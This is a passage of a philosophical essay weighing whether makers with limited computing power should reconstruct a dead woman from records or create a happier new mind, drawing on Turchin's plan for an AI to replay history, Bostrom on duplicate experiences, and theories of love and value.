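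The landscape also has its peak in the wrong place. If being like oneself were what mattered, the best person to create would be another copy of oneself. An invented woman who shared the great-grandson's opinions and sense of humour could easily be more like him than a great-grandmother who disapproved of nearly everything he does. People who want their dead back don't usually want them for the resemblance, and a son can badly miss a father he never agreed with about anything.

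Cannell adds that if reviving a specific person is better than creating a hypothetical one, then creating someone who partly resembles a historical person is also better, and more so the closer the resemblance. As with the grandfather known from one page, this follows only if the preference grows with fidelity instead of depending on a threshold.

Someone who replied to the critic put the argument from closeness more simply. They said they would rather live in an afterlife with their grandparents than with somebody's "better designs", and asked who was to judge what counted as better. The preference is hard to dispute, because it is about what the writer wants. The question is less convincing, because people rarely disagree about whether it is better to be free of migraines, even if they can disagree about whether a hermit scientist has a better life than somebody in constant bliss.

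### A chain of parents

Turchin argues that reviving one person creates a duty to revive others. If he brought back only one woman, she would be lonely, and she would have the same obligation to her parents and other dead relatives that he had to his. He extends this reasoning to everyone who has ever lived, and maybe to animals as well. Cannell predicted a similar chain in his argument with gjm, but he based it on what people would want rather than on duty.

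This chain is a reason for a society with the resources for only one mind to hesitate over Anna. Going back ten generations, she has 2,046 ancestors if nobody appears in the family tree twice. If the society can't revive any of them, Anna may grieve for some, and her makers should consider that grief when they estimate how good her life would be.

Berta may have a similar problem. She remembers a mother who never existed, and may ask her makers for one. They could avoid this by giving her memories of parents whose deaths she had come to terms with years ago. Anna's makers can't change whether the original died still grieving for her mother.

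The chain also depends on each revived person being the original, because someone who only resembles a dead woman has no duty to her parents. A commenter on Cannell's post noticed that his recreated father would differ somewhat from the real one, and his grandfather would differ more. This didn't worry him, because nobody would be able to tell. But if the duty is owed to real ancestors, a chain that passes through a badly rebuilt father may produce grandparents who aren't anyone's real ancestors.

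### Reviving others in the hope of being revived

Another argument in the thread appeals to the makers' self-interest. People who create minds may die one day too, so they will want the answer to "should I rescue people or create new people?" to be "rescue people". The idea resembles a pension scheme in which workers support the previous generation and expect the next to support them.

A society could have good reasons to start such a scheme. If people trusted it, they would be less afraid of dying, and their relief would matter on any view that values welfare. Bostrom says the interests of existing people should guide the creation of new beings, and those interests could include being revived.

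But wanting an answer to be right isn't evidence that it is. The woman from 1890 also can't contribute to the scheme. The makers could reassure the living just as well by promising to revive only people who die after it starts. The makers may not need the scheme either, since people who can run a mind on a computer can presumably keep backups of their own. The argument is a better case for insuring the makers than for reviving Anna.

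### Keeping what already exists

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended one kind of conservatism in an essay published posthumously in 2011. He thought we have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Someone who only wants to maximize value will exchange a good painting for any slightly better one. Cohen thought this attitude treats the painting only as a container for value and overlooks the painting itself. But he accepted that a large enough improvement could still justify a replacement.

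Cohen distinguished this from personal attachment. He had used the same eraser since he was a young lecturer and didn't want a better one, and he didn't expect anyone else to feel the same about it. But a beautiful building gives even people who have never visited it some reason to want it to survive.

This is a good argument against switching off Anna to make Berta, but it works equally well against switching off Berta to make Anna, because it applies to whichever woman already exists. This is true even if bringing back the dead has some special value.

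When neither woman's simulation is running, Cohen's argument seems to support preserving only the trunk of letters. The woman who wrote them doesn't exist, so the makers can't lose her. The argument would apply to her only if it covered restoration as well as preservation.

The extension isn't absurd. It would be odd to think that saving a painting from a fire is very important but that bringing it back afterward, if we really could, is unimportant. The question rarely arises because burned paintings can't be brought back, and people usually get a replica instead. After the Second World War, for example, Poles rebuilt Warsaw's Old Town, which the Germans had destroyed, partly from eighteenth-century paintings of the city. They could have built more comfortable housing, and many people are glad they didn't. But it is hard to say whether they restored the old town or built a new one as a tribute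 to it.

If a repairer takes a watch apart, cleans the pieces and puts them back together, the owner gets the same watch back and may prefer it to a better one. If somebody melts the pieces down and a craftsman makes another watch from photographs, the owner gets a new watch. So even if Cohen's argument covers restoration, it favours Anna only if she is more like the repaired watch than the one made from photographs.

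### Why love doesn't transfer to a duplicate

Anna's relatives may want her rebuilt because they love the woman who died, a reason that doesn't depend on how valuable she is. A widower whose wife died last year is a better example than a great-grandson who never met Anna. The widower can have his wife rebuilt from her messages, recordings and DNA, or let the makers use the computer for a happier stranger.

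The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in 2003 that loving somebody partly consists of valuing one's relationship with them. He was arguing against the view that we love people for qualities such as kindness and wit. If that view were right, the widower should have been willing to exchange his wife for an equally kind and witty woman, and happy to exchange her for a kinder one. On Kolodny's account, he wasn't willing because he had spent twenty years with his wife and had no relationship with the other woman.

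Christopher Grau, another philosopher, has used cases of perfect duplicates to reach a similar conclusion. He thinks the history we share with a person can matter to love in its own right, so someone with all the same qualities but a different history isn't an adequate replacement. He has also written about *Solaris*, a story in which a mysterious planet uses a widower's memories to produce a double of his dead wife.

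Kolodny and Grau explain why the widower wouldn't accept Berta as a substitute, however happy she was. But their arguments also apply to Anna if she is only a likeness, because then she never married him either. He might still find her company comforting and in time love her for her own sake, but that would be a new relationship, which he could also have with Berta.

Love therefore makes it matter more whether Anna is the original. If she is, the widower has a reason to choose her that a stranger's extra happiness, however great, need not outweigh. If she isn't, he is choosing between two strangers, one of whom looks and talks like his wife, which some widowers would want very much and others would find unbearable.

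### Experiments with copying machines

Psychologists have found that even young children care about more than an object's qualities. In experiments reported in 2008, Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuring trick to persuade children aged three to six that a machine could make perfect copies of objects. The children were less likely to accept a copy of a blanket or soft toy they were attached to than a copy of an ordinary favourite toy. Many also valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but they did not show this preference with another kind of valuable object.

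In later experiments, Hood, Bloom and Nathalia Gjersoe appeared to copy a live hamster. Children aged five and six thought the copy had more of the hamster's physical features than of its memories. This suggests that some people may doubt Anna is the original because they don't believe a machine can copy a mind, even when they are told it has.

The results fit what Kolodny and Grau say about history, since the objects the children treated as special were ones that they or somebody famous had kept for years. But the results only show what people prefer, and a preference that appears early in life can still be a mistake.

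These experiments also don't test the choice that Anna's makers face, because the children could have the original back. Nobody can give the widower his wife as she was, and Anna and Berta would both be simulations. A closer experiment would offer a child whose blanket had burned either an exact copy or a softer, warmer blanket. Many children would probably take the copy. That would suggest people want a good likeness when they can't have the original, but it wouldn't show that they thought the old blanket had come back.

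### When a chance that Anna is the original is enough

Suppose that Anna's life would be worth 60 and Berta's 80, as before, and that bringing back someone who has died is worth 40 on top of the welfare in the new life. Assume that Anna's 60 already accounts for any suffering involved in reconstructing her. The 40 excludes separate claims that the dead might have, such as the second chance that *Righting past wrongs by recovering past lives via simulation* proposes for people whose lives went badly.

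The makers get the extra 40 only if Anna is the original. If the probability of this is p, making Anna has an expected value of 60 + 40p, and she is the better choice when:

60 + 40p > 80

This is true when the probability p is more than one half. In general, p must be greater than the difference in value between the two lives, divided by the bonus for restoring someone.

A one-in-ten chance that Anna is the original adds only 4 to her side. That would be enough if the two lives were equally good, but it doesn't make up a difference of 20. For Anna to win at those odds, the bonus would have to be more than 200, over three times the value of the life she would get. If Berta's life were worth more than 100, Anna would lose even if she were certainly the original. Shulman and Bostrom think designers might create "super-beneficiaries", minds far better than ours at turning resources into well-being.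 If Berta were one, her life might be worth thousands.

The makers can estimate p by multiplying the chance that a person can survive as records at all by the chance that, if so, these particular letters contain enough of the original. If they put the first at 60% and the second at 10%, p is 6%, which is probably still too high for somebody who left only a trunk of letters.

### Where the 40 could come from

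So far the bonus is only a made-up number. Moral theories justify it in different ways, and some don't justify it at all.

One reason that doesn't depend on nostalgia or attachment comes from the critical-level view, held by some philosophers who dislike the total view's preference for huge populations. On this view, a new life makes the world better only by the amount its welfare exceeds some fixed level. If that level is 40, Berta's life counts as 40 instead of 80. If Anna is somebody new, her life counts as 20. But if she is the original, the makers are extending a life that the theory has already counted, so her whole 60 counts. Anna's expected value is 20 + 40p and Berta's is 40, so Anna wins if p is more than one half, the same result as with the bonus.

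Ranking outcomes by average welfare has nearly the same effect in a large population. The bonus then equals the welfare of an average life, because a new person raises the average only if their welfare is above it. Both views have unattractive consequences. On the critical-level view, adding somebody whose life is worth 30 makes the world worse, even though she may be very glad to be alive.

A person-affecting view changes more than the bonus. On a strict version, Berta's happiness gives nobody a reason to create her, and neither does Anna's if she is somebody new. Any chance that Anna is the original is then enough to favour creating her over Berta, since 60p is more than zero. That seems too low a bar, because the makers would have to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of giving a dead woman more life to the certainty of a wonderful life for Berta. Anybody who believes that making happy people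 is even slightly good will reject the strict version.

If Parfit is right that psychological continuity matters even without identity, the makers should multiply the 40 by the fraction of the original's psychology that Anna continues, not by the probability that she is strictly the original. If she continued 3% of it, her bonus would be 1.2. She would need to continue more than half to beat Berta.

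| View | What happens to the 40 | When Anna is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal total view | It disappears. | Never, while Berta's life is better. |
| Critical level of 40 | It stays, because only a new life has to clear the level. | When the chance that she is the original is above one half. |
| Strict person-affecting view | No bonus is needed, because Berta's 80 gives no reason to make her. | When there is any chance that she is the original. |
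| Cohen's conservatism, covering only preservation | It disappears. | Never, on this ground. |
| Cohen's conservatism, extended to restoration | It stays, but Cohen gives no figure for it. | When the chance is above 20 divided by the bonus. |
| Parfit's view that continuity matters | It shrinks with the amount of continuity. | When she continues more than half of the original. |
| Love for the original | It may be far more than 40 for a widower and nothing for a stranger. | It depends on who is choosing. |

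Someone unsure which view is right could give each some weight. The strict person-affecting view favors helping Anna and the total view favors helping Berta, but how strongly they do so is hard to compare, because Berta's 80 counts only under the total view.

### What relatives may choose and what a planner should choose

The widower may use his own computer to rebuild his wife, even if he could use it to make a new person who would be happier. People may pay for a relative's operation when the same money would do more good elsewhere, and a couple may have a child of their own when a donor's embryo would probably be healthier. Morality would be very demanding if people could never put their own family first. But this wouldn't justify rebuilding his wife if her life would be miserable.

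An official who allocates public computing power, by contrast, shouldn't give the wife's welfare extra weight because the widower loves her, just as a hospital shouldn't give a kidney to whichever patient has the most devoted husband. Cannell's landscape of closeness can't guide the official, because she would have to decide whose landscape to follow.

The official should still count the widower's own welfare. If having Anna would improve his life by 25, making her is worth 85 in total, which is more than Berta's 80. The official could choose Anna for this reason even if there were no chance that Anna was the original. But she also has to count the benefits Berta would bring to others. If Berta would befriend a lonely neighbour and improve his life by 10, her total rises to 90, and she is again the better choice. Bostrom's condition about equal benefits to others requires this comparison,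 which is easy to forget because the widower can write to the official, while the neighbour doesn't know that Berta is a possibility.

The official also mustn't count the widower's happiness twice, once as his 25 and again as part of the 40. The 40 is for restoring a person who has died, whoever she was. If there is a good impartial reason for that bonus, such as a critical level, a pauper with no family gets the same bonus as a much-loved wife, provided both rebuilt minds are equally likely to be the original person. Adding up the happiness of relatives gives the pauper nothing and favours people with large families, and perhaps famous people too. One commenter on Cannell's post suggested that the best strategy for somebody in the distant past who wanted revival was to become famous and write an autobiography, and an official who wanted to be fair to the dead would have to limit how much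 that helped.

For the woman who died in 1890, a 6% chance of being the original adds 2.4 to Anna's 60. Her great-grandson would enjoy meeting her, which might add 5. The total is 67.4, so an official who accepted these figures should make Berta. If the computer belonged to the great-grandson, he could still choose Anna, but mostly for his own sake.

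## Replaying a painful past to recover its people

The comparison between Anna and Berta assumed that Anna's 60 already accounted for any suffering involved in reconstructing her. Some proposals would cause a lot of suffering, because the makers would recover Anna by simulating her whole life and the century around it.

### Turchin's six steps

Turchin wants an AI to simulate human history and collect the people in it as they die. The plan has six steps:

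1. The AI gathers everything that survives about the past, including brain scans, written sources, video and archaeological finds. It picks a starting date, perhaps 3000 BC, when writing appeared, or perhaps the early twentieth century, when records become plentiful.
2. It starts a simulation from what it knows of that date and steers it towards known events. Homer must write the *Iliad*, for example.
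3. Whenever a simulated person dies, it saves the state of that person's mind.
4. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and works out only their after-effects.
5. At the end, it has approximate models of the minds of most people who ever lived, as they were when they died.
6. It starts these minds again in a second simulation, an afterlife that may at first look like the one their religion promised. The AI gradually tells them the truth and improves their mental abilities so that they can adapt.

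The later starting date would leave out the woman who died in 1890, so assume the earlier one.

Turchin gives a practical reason for simulating everybody. To simulate one person's life, the AI must also simulate parts of the lives of the hundreds or thousands of people that person met, and most of that work would be wasted if it kept only the one person. A single piece of evidence can also help reconstruct many people. For example, a record that a town had a tower reveals something about what everyone in the town knew.

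He adds that the replay could be physical, with living people on a stage set, as in the film *The Truman Show*, and tiny robots steering events. Nobody could then doubt that the people in it were conscious.

### What the replay costs

Suppose the original's life contained 10 units of suffering and the afterlife offers 100 units of happiness. Anna has to go through the suffering to reach the happiness. If Berta's makers can write her an adult mind and start it in the afterlife, she gets the same happiness without the suffering.

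This leaves out whatever was good in the original's life. Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, doubts that creating an ancestor simulation would be wrong, because history contains immense happiness as well as misery and most people are glad to have existed. He also asks whether it might be wrong not to create one. If Anna's replayed life contained 15 units of happiness alongside the 10 of suffering, it would be worth living even without an afterlife. But Berta's makers could use the same computing time to give her some extra years with the 15 units of happiness and without the 10 of suffering.

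Berta might suffer too. Emma, the scrambled emulation, suffered a great deal while her makers were putting her together, and MakoYass argued that a mind has consistent memories only if it has lived a consistent life. Berta may therefore also need a simulated childhood. Her makers can choose a happy one, but Anna's makers have to use the original's childhood, and MakoYass thought most real people's lives were "pretty miserable".

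The suffering also grows with the number of people in the replay. If Anna's life brought in a thousand other conscious people, each with 10 units of suffering, the makers would cause 10,010 units of suffering to give one woman 100 units of happiness. That would be indefensible unless the others also benefited. Utopia or Dystopia's *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (2013) argues that advanced civilisations may have good ethical and scientific reasons to prohibit realistic ancestor simulations.

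### Whether later joy makes up for it

In *Resurrection through simulation*, Cannell replies that the suffering is finite and fairly small, and that the afterlife could bring tremendous joy. This is a reasonable answer to give Anna. The AI saves her mind when she dies and restarts it in the afterlife, so the Anna who suffers also receives the compensation, whether or not she is the woman who died in 1890.

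But the reply only shows that making Anna is better than making nobody. A painful operation is justified only if the patient can't be cured painlessly. The makers can't give Anna the afterlife without the replay, but they can give it to Berta without one. To choose Anna, they need a reason to want her in particular that is worth more than the 10 units. If p is the chance that Anna is the original, the bonus of 40 used earlier for restoring a dead person makes her expected value 90 + 40p. Berta's is 100, so p would have to be more than one in four.

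Cannell also points out that very few people would rather not exist than suffer as they do. He adds that evolution culls existential pessimists. This weakens the point, because if natural selection made people want to live however their lives were going, their wanting to live is poor evidence that their lives are going well.

His last suggestion, which he calls speculative, is that past suffering might make the joy feel greater at first. Someone who has been hungry for years may enjoy a meal more than someone who hasn't. But the memory of hunger causes this, and Berta's makers could give her that memory without starving anyone.

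### Whether the same pain counts twice

The commenter on Cannell's post who held something like the Ignore-Copies view gave a more radical reply. They argued that the woman's suffering has already happened, so an exact copy of it makes nothing worse, and asked why the date when somebody runs a program should matter morally.

Another commenter answered that Nick Bostrom disagrees. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences that feel the same, a view he calls Duplication, or a single experience, which he calls Unification. This question is separate from personal identity, because someone could hold that a single person was having two identical experiences at once.

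Bostrom defends Duplication by imagining that someone could copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no objection to making it based on how anyone feels. He finds this far-fetched, because torture is no less wrong if a brain in the same state exists somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, such a brain almost certainly does exist, so Unification, like Ignore-Copies, would imply that nobody can ever cause any pain or pleasure.

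He thinks Unification would also cause a problem for science. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, a few observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 degrees. We can trust our own reading because far more observers see the true value than a wrong one. But on Unification, each exact experience exists only once, so mistaken readings are as common as correct ones.

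Bostrom's argument applies to copies separated by time as well as by distance, so it covers Anna's replay, which would come centuries after the original's life. He says that if Unification is true, your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that some other brain had already been through. Anna's case would be just as strange, because she would add no experience to the world while her life matched the original's exactly, but would start to add some whenever a mistake by the engineers made her life differ.

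Bostrom found only one philosopher, Arnold Zuboff, who had explicitly defended Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap one small part at a time until the brains have exchanged all their matter. If you start at the left end, you finish at the right end, yet there is no moment when you cross the table. Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answered that there are two brains and two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we call yours.

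In 2008, a mailing list contributor who signed himself Bruno called the argument from the infinite universe "wishful thinking". Bostrom suggests that the question of whether there are one or two experiences gets part of its meaning from what would follow for ethics, so the ethical consequences are a fair test, even though an inconvenient conclusion can be correct. Bruno thought that ethics would survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories would still be more common than others. Anyone who accepts this has a reason not to replay a painful history, because the replay would make it more common.

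Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes that a difference between two brains that might be one's own matters only if one could detect it from the inside. Anna can't tell her toothache from the original's, so on this principle hers matters just as much. The principle doesn't settle whether two equal toothaches are worse than one, since a supporter of Unification would say there is only one toothache.

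Even if Unification is correct, it won't help Anna's makers much. It applies only to exact copies, and hardly anybody who has died left enough behind to make one, so most of Anna's life would be guesswork. If the original burned her hand on a Tuesday and Anna burns hers on a Friday, with different people in the room, Anna's pain is a new one.

Bostrom's paper also suggests an exotic way to make the pain count for less. He imagines a computer whose parts each respond correctly only 99% of the time, but which happens to run a whole program without an error. Any exact level of unreliability at which the experience vanished would be arbitrary, so he proposes that there can be a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85, which feels no different from a whole one. The makers could then run Anna's bad years on unreliable parts and her afterlife on good ones. But if a program took a billion steps,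 fewer than one run in 10^4,000,000 on such parts would finish without an error, and a human life would need far more steps.

Faster hardware is a more practical idea. At a million times normal speed, a miserable decade would be over in about five minutes. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether we should measure the length of an experience by the clock or by how long it seems to the person having it. Speeding up the replay would shorten Anna's suffering only if the clock is the right measure, which is hard to believe, because she would still feel every day of the ten years.

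### Skipping the worst moments

Cannell thinks the makers can repair people only after they die in the simulation, because each person's history depends on everyone else's. Sending a doctor with modern medicine to a sick child in 1885 might seem kinder, but if the child lives, she may grow up and marry a man who would otherwise have married somebody else, and fifty years later the town will be full of different people.

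Turchin's fourth step avoids this by leaving the events alone and removing only the experience. If a simulated man is burning to death, the AI turns off what he feels and approximates what the pain would have done to his mind. Turchin would set the threshold at a level of suffering most people never reach, so that skipping the experience wouldn't affect who they are. But a threshold that high also wouldn't spare most of them much. If only 1 of Anna's 10 units is above it, she still has to go through the other 9, which might include a winter of hunger and the death of a son.

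The makers could lower the threshold, but Turchin recognises a problem. If the AI can work out what a terrible night would do to Anna without simulating it, it can presumably do the same for ordinary nights, and then nobody needs the simulation. If it can't, every skipped night makes Anna a little less like the original. So a more faithful copy has to suffer more, and someone who wants to come back as an exact copy has to relive all the suffering of their life. Turchin accepts that not everyone loves their fate enough to do that, even if paradise follows.

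In his own example, a man has a bad night with a toothache and then has to decide whether to pay for an implant. No record shows what he chose. The AI could simulate the whole night, which would make the man's decision easy to predict, or it could skip the night and choose for him at random.

One tooth hardly matters, but the same method would have to handle grief, illness and quarrels, after which people decide whether to emigrate or leave a husband. Suppose the original made thirty important decisions after nights that the AI skips, and the AI has a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly. It would have about a 4% chance of getting all thirty right. Turchin relies on random choices in other universes to make up for the errors, which raises the problems with Smith and Simpson again.

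Skipping also makes Anna more like Berta. Anna wakes up remembering a terrible night that the simulation never ran. The memory is true if she is the original, who went through that night in the nineteenth century, but false, like Berta's memories, if she is somebody new. When the makers skip everything, they are writing memories into an adult mind, which is how they would make Berta.

That is close to Turchin's method of adjusting a general model of the mind. He thinks this method is relatively simple when there is plenty of well-organised data, but that simulating the whole life makes more sense when a lot is missing. The replay would therefore be most useful for people who left few records, but it would also recover them least accurately. The simulated person would suffer through a whole lifetime and probably still not be the person the replay was meant to recover.

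### Running history backwards

Turchin mentions that the AI could also run the simulation backwards, from known outcomes to the past. A backwards run would reach the original's last morning before the rest of her life, so the makers could save her mind there and stop. Anna would then wake up with all her troubles behind her, without anyone having replayed them.

This would work for her, but not for people who died later. To get back to 1890, the AI has to pass through two world wars and the whole lives of everyone born after 1890 who died before the run began. If it continues to 1790 to recover somebody else, it passes through her whole life too.

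It is also unclear whether a backwards run would hurt any less. At every moment, the simulated woman's brain would contain memories of what came earlier in her life. If those brain states produce any experience, she would seem to herself to be living forwards, and the burn would seem to come before the pain. Someone could argue that a mind has experiences only if its earlier states cause its later ones, which they wouldn't here. A backwards run would then be a painless way to calculate who she was, but it would be reckless to rely on that theory when simulating two world wars.

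The calculation would also need information that nobody has. Cannell thinks reversing the physics directly would take a ridiculous amount of computing power, as well as the exact state of every atom on Earth and every photon that has left it. With less information, each step back leads to many possible pasts, and the AI has to guess between them as it would in a forward run.

A commenter suggested building an enormous telescope around the sun to collect light from every period of history, which is still bouncing off dust between the stars. The result would be a recording, so making it wouldn't cause the people in it to suffer again. But the light would show only what people looked like, not what they thought, and the commenter was unsure whether anyone could reconstruct minds from it without creating the pain again.

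### The people who left no trace

The village where the original lived had a laundress, and the only evidence of her is an account book entry for "washing, 2s." The AI can't leave her out, because somebody has to do the washing. It needs either an unconscious stand-in or an invented person, here called Clara.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, allows for simulations of a civilisation's history "or variations thereof", so they could contain invented people. Turchin's plan would include a great many. He says people who left almost no traces must be either non-player characters or completely random. The random ones would still be typical of their time: they would belong to a tribe, speak its language and know how to hunt mammoths.

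If Clara is a stand-in, she feels nothing and the replay does not harm her, but it would harm the people around her. Dainton distinguishes simulations that many conscious people share from solitary ones, in which only the subject is conscious. He thinks the inhabitants of a shared world are less deceived than they might seem, because they have real company and can agree about what is in the room. Anna's world would be somewhere in between. A replay of a life in 3000 BC, when hardly anybody left a trace, would be close to solitary. A man could spend his whole life among stand-ins and learn only in the afterlife that nobody else in his simulated village had ever felt anything.

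Like the husband's simulated wife, stand-ins who do more than deliver the washing may have to be conscious to be convincing. Even if they feel nothing, they might have moral standing because of their autonomy, as on Mogensen's view. In that case, it might still be wrong to fill a village with them and delete them afterwards.

### What the makers owe Clara

Suppose the AI makes Clara conscious. She is then an invented mind living two doors from Anna, a reconstructed one. She has toothache in the same week as Anna and dies of cholera in the same year. Turchin's third step, in which the AI saves the mind of anyone who dies in the simulation, seems to give Clara an afterlife too. Cannell says that many other historical people might be "brought along for the ride" when the makers recover those they love, but he places the least value on people who aren't modelled on anyone in particular. Makers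 who shared his ranking and were short of computing power might let Anna into the afterlife and leave Clara out.

If one conscious person in ten were reconstructed, the ten would together experience 100 units of suffering and the one afterlife would provide 100 units of happiness, for a net gain of zero. If all ten had an afterlife, the net gain would be 900 units. Creating ten Bertas directly in the afterlife would have produced 1,000.

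The main objection is to how the makers treat Clara, more than to the totals. Anna's pain is at least part of the process of recovering her, but Clara gets nothing from her own. She has cholera so that the village will be realistic and Anna will be recovered accurately. If Clara then gets no afterlife, the makers have used her for someone else's benefit and discarded her.

The makers can't blame the cholera on nature either. In *Natural evil*, Dainton suggests that people who believe in a good God could explain disease and earthquakes by supposing that we live in a simulation whose programmers are at fault. Nobody was to blame when a real laundress caught cholera in the nineteenth century, but Clara's makers chose to include cholera in her village. Dainton says that inflicting agonising pain on innocent people is wrong whether their flesh is real or simulated. So the makers owe Clara something,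 much as the mill company owed something to the woman who died behind its locked doors.

A defender of the reconstructed-only afterlife could say that Clara has no complaint, because her life was worth living and she would never have existed otherwise. The couple who killed their son to buy a boat could have said the same about him. The defender could also say that the afterlife is for bringing back the dead, and Clara was never one of them. That might have been a reason to make Anna instead of Clara before either existed, but by the end of the replay both women have lived and died in the simulation, and both would like to wake up. If Anna is the original, she has also already had a whole life in the nineteenth century, so it would be odd to give her a third chance to be happy before Clara has had a second.

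Since the two women have equal standing, the AI should use the same threshold for both when it decides which pain is too much to bear, but they don't have to suffer equally. Anna's makers have to give her a toothache in March because it is in the records, but no record shows that the laundress had one. The makers should keep Clara healthy if that wouldn't change what happens to Anna, and give her a warm house and a kind husband if the village would stay the same. IEET's *Abolition and the Simulation Argument* discusses whether people who create simulated lives would have to minimize the suffering in them, and perhaps provide endless bliss. The makers can at least defend Anna's suffering by saying that they had to follow the original's life, but they have much less of an excuse for Clara's.

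They would also have to tell her the truth eventually. Dainton takes seriously the objection that whoever runs an ancestor simulation deceives billions of people for thousands of years, though he thinks future makers might decide that the gift of existence outweighs the deception. In Turchin's afterlife, Anna would learn that she had been living in a copy of the past and that her makers had built her to match someone from the real past. Clara would learn that they had made her up because of a line in an account book. She might want to find the children she remembers, and if they were conscious in the simulation, they should be in the afterlife too.

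If the computer has room for only one of the two women, the makers could draw lots. But they knew how much room there was before they started, so they shouldn't have put more conscious people into the village than they could take out of it.
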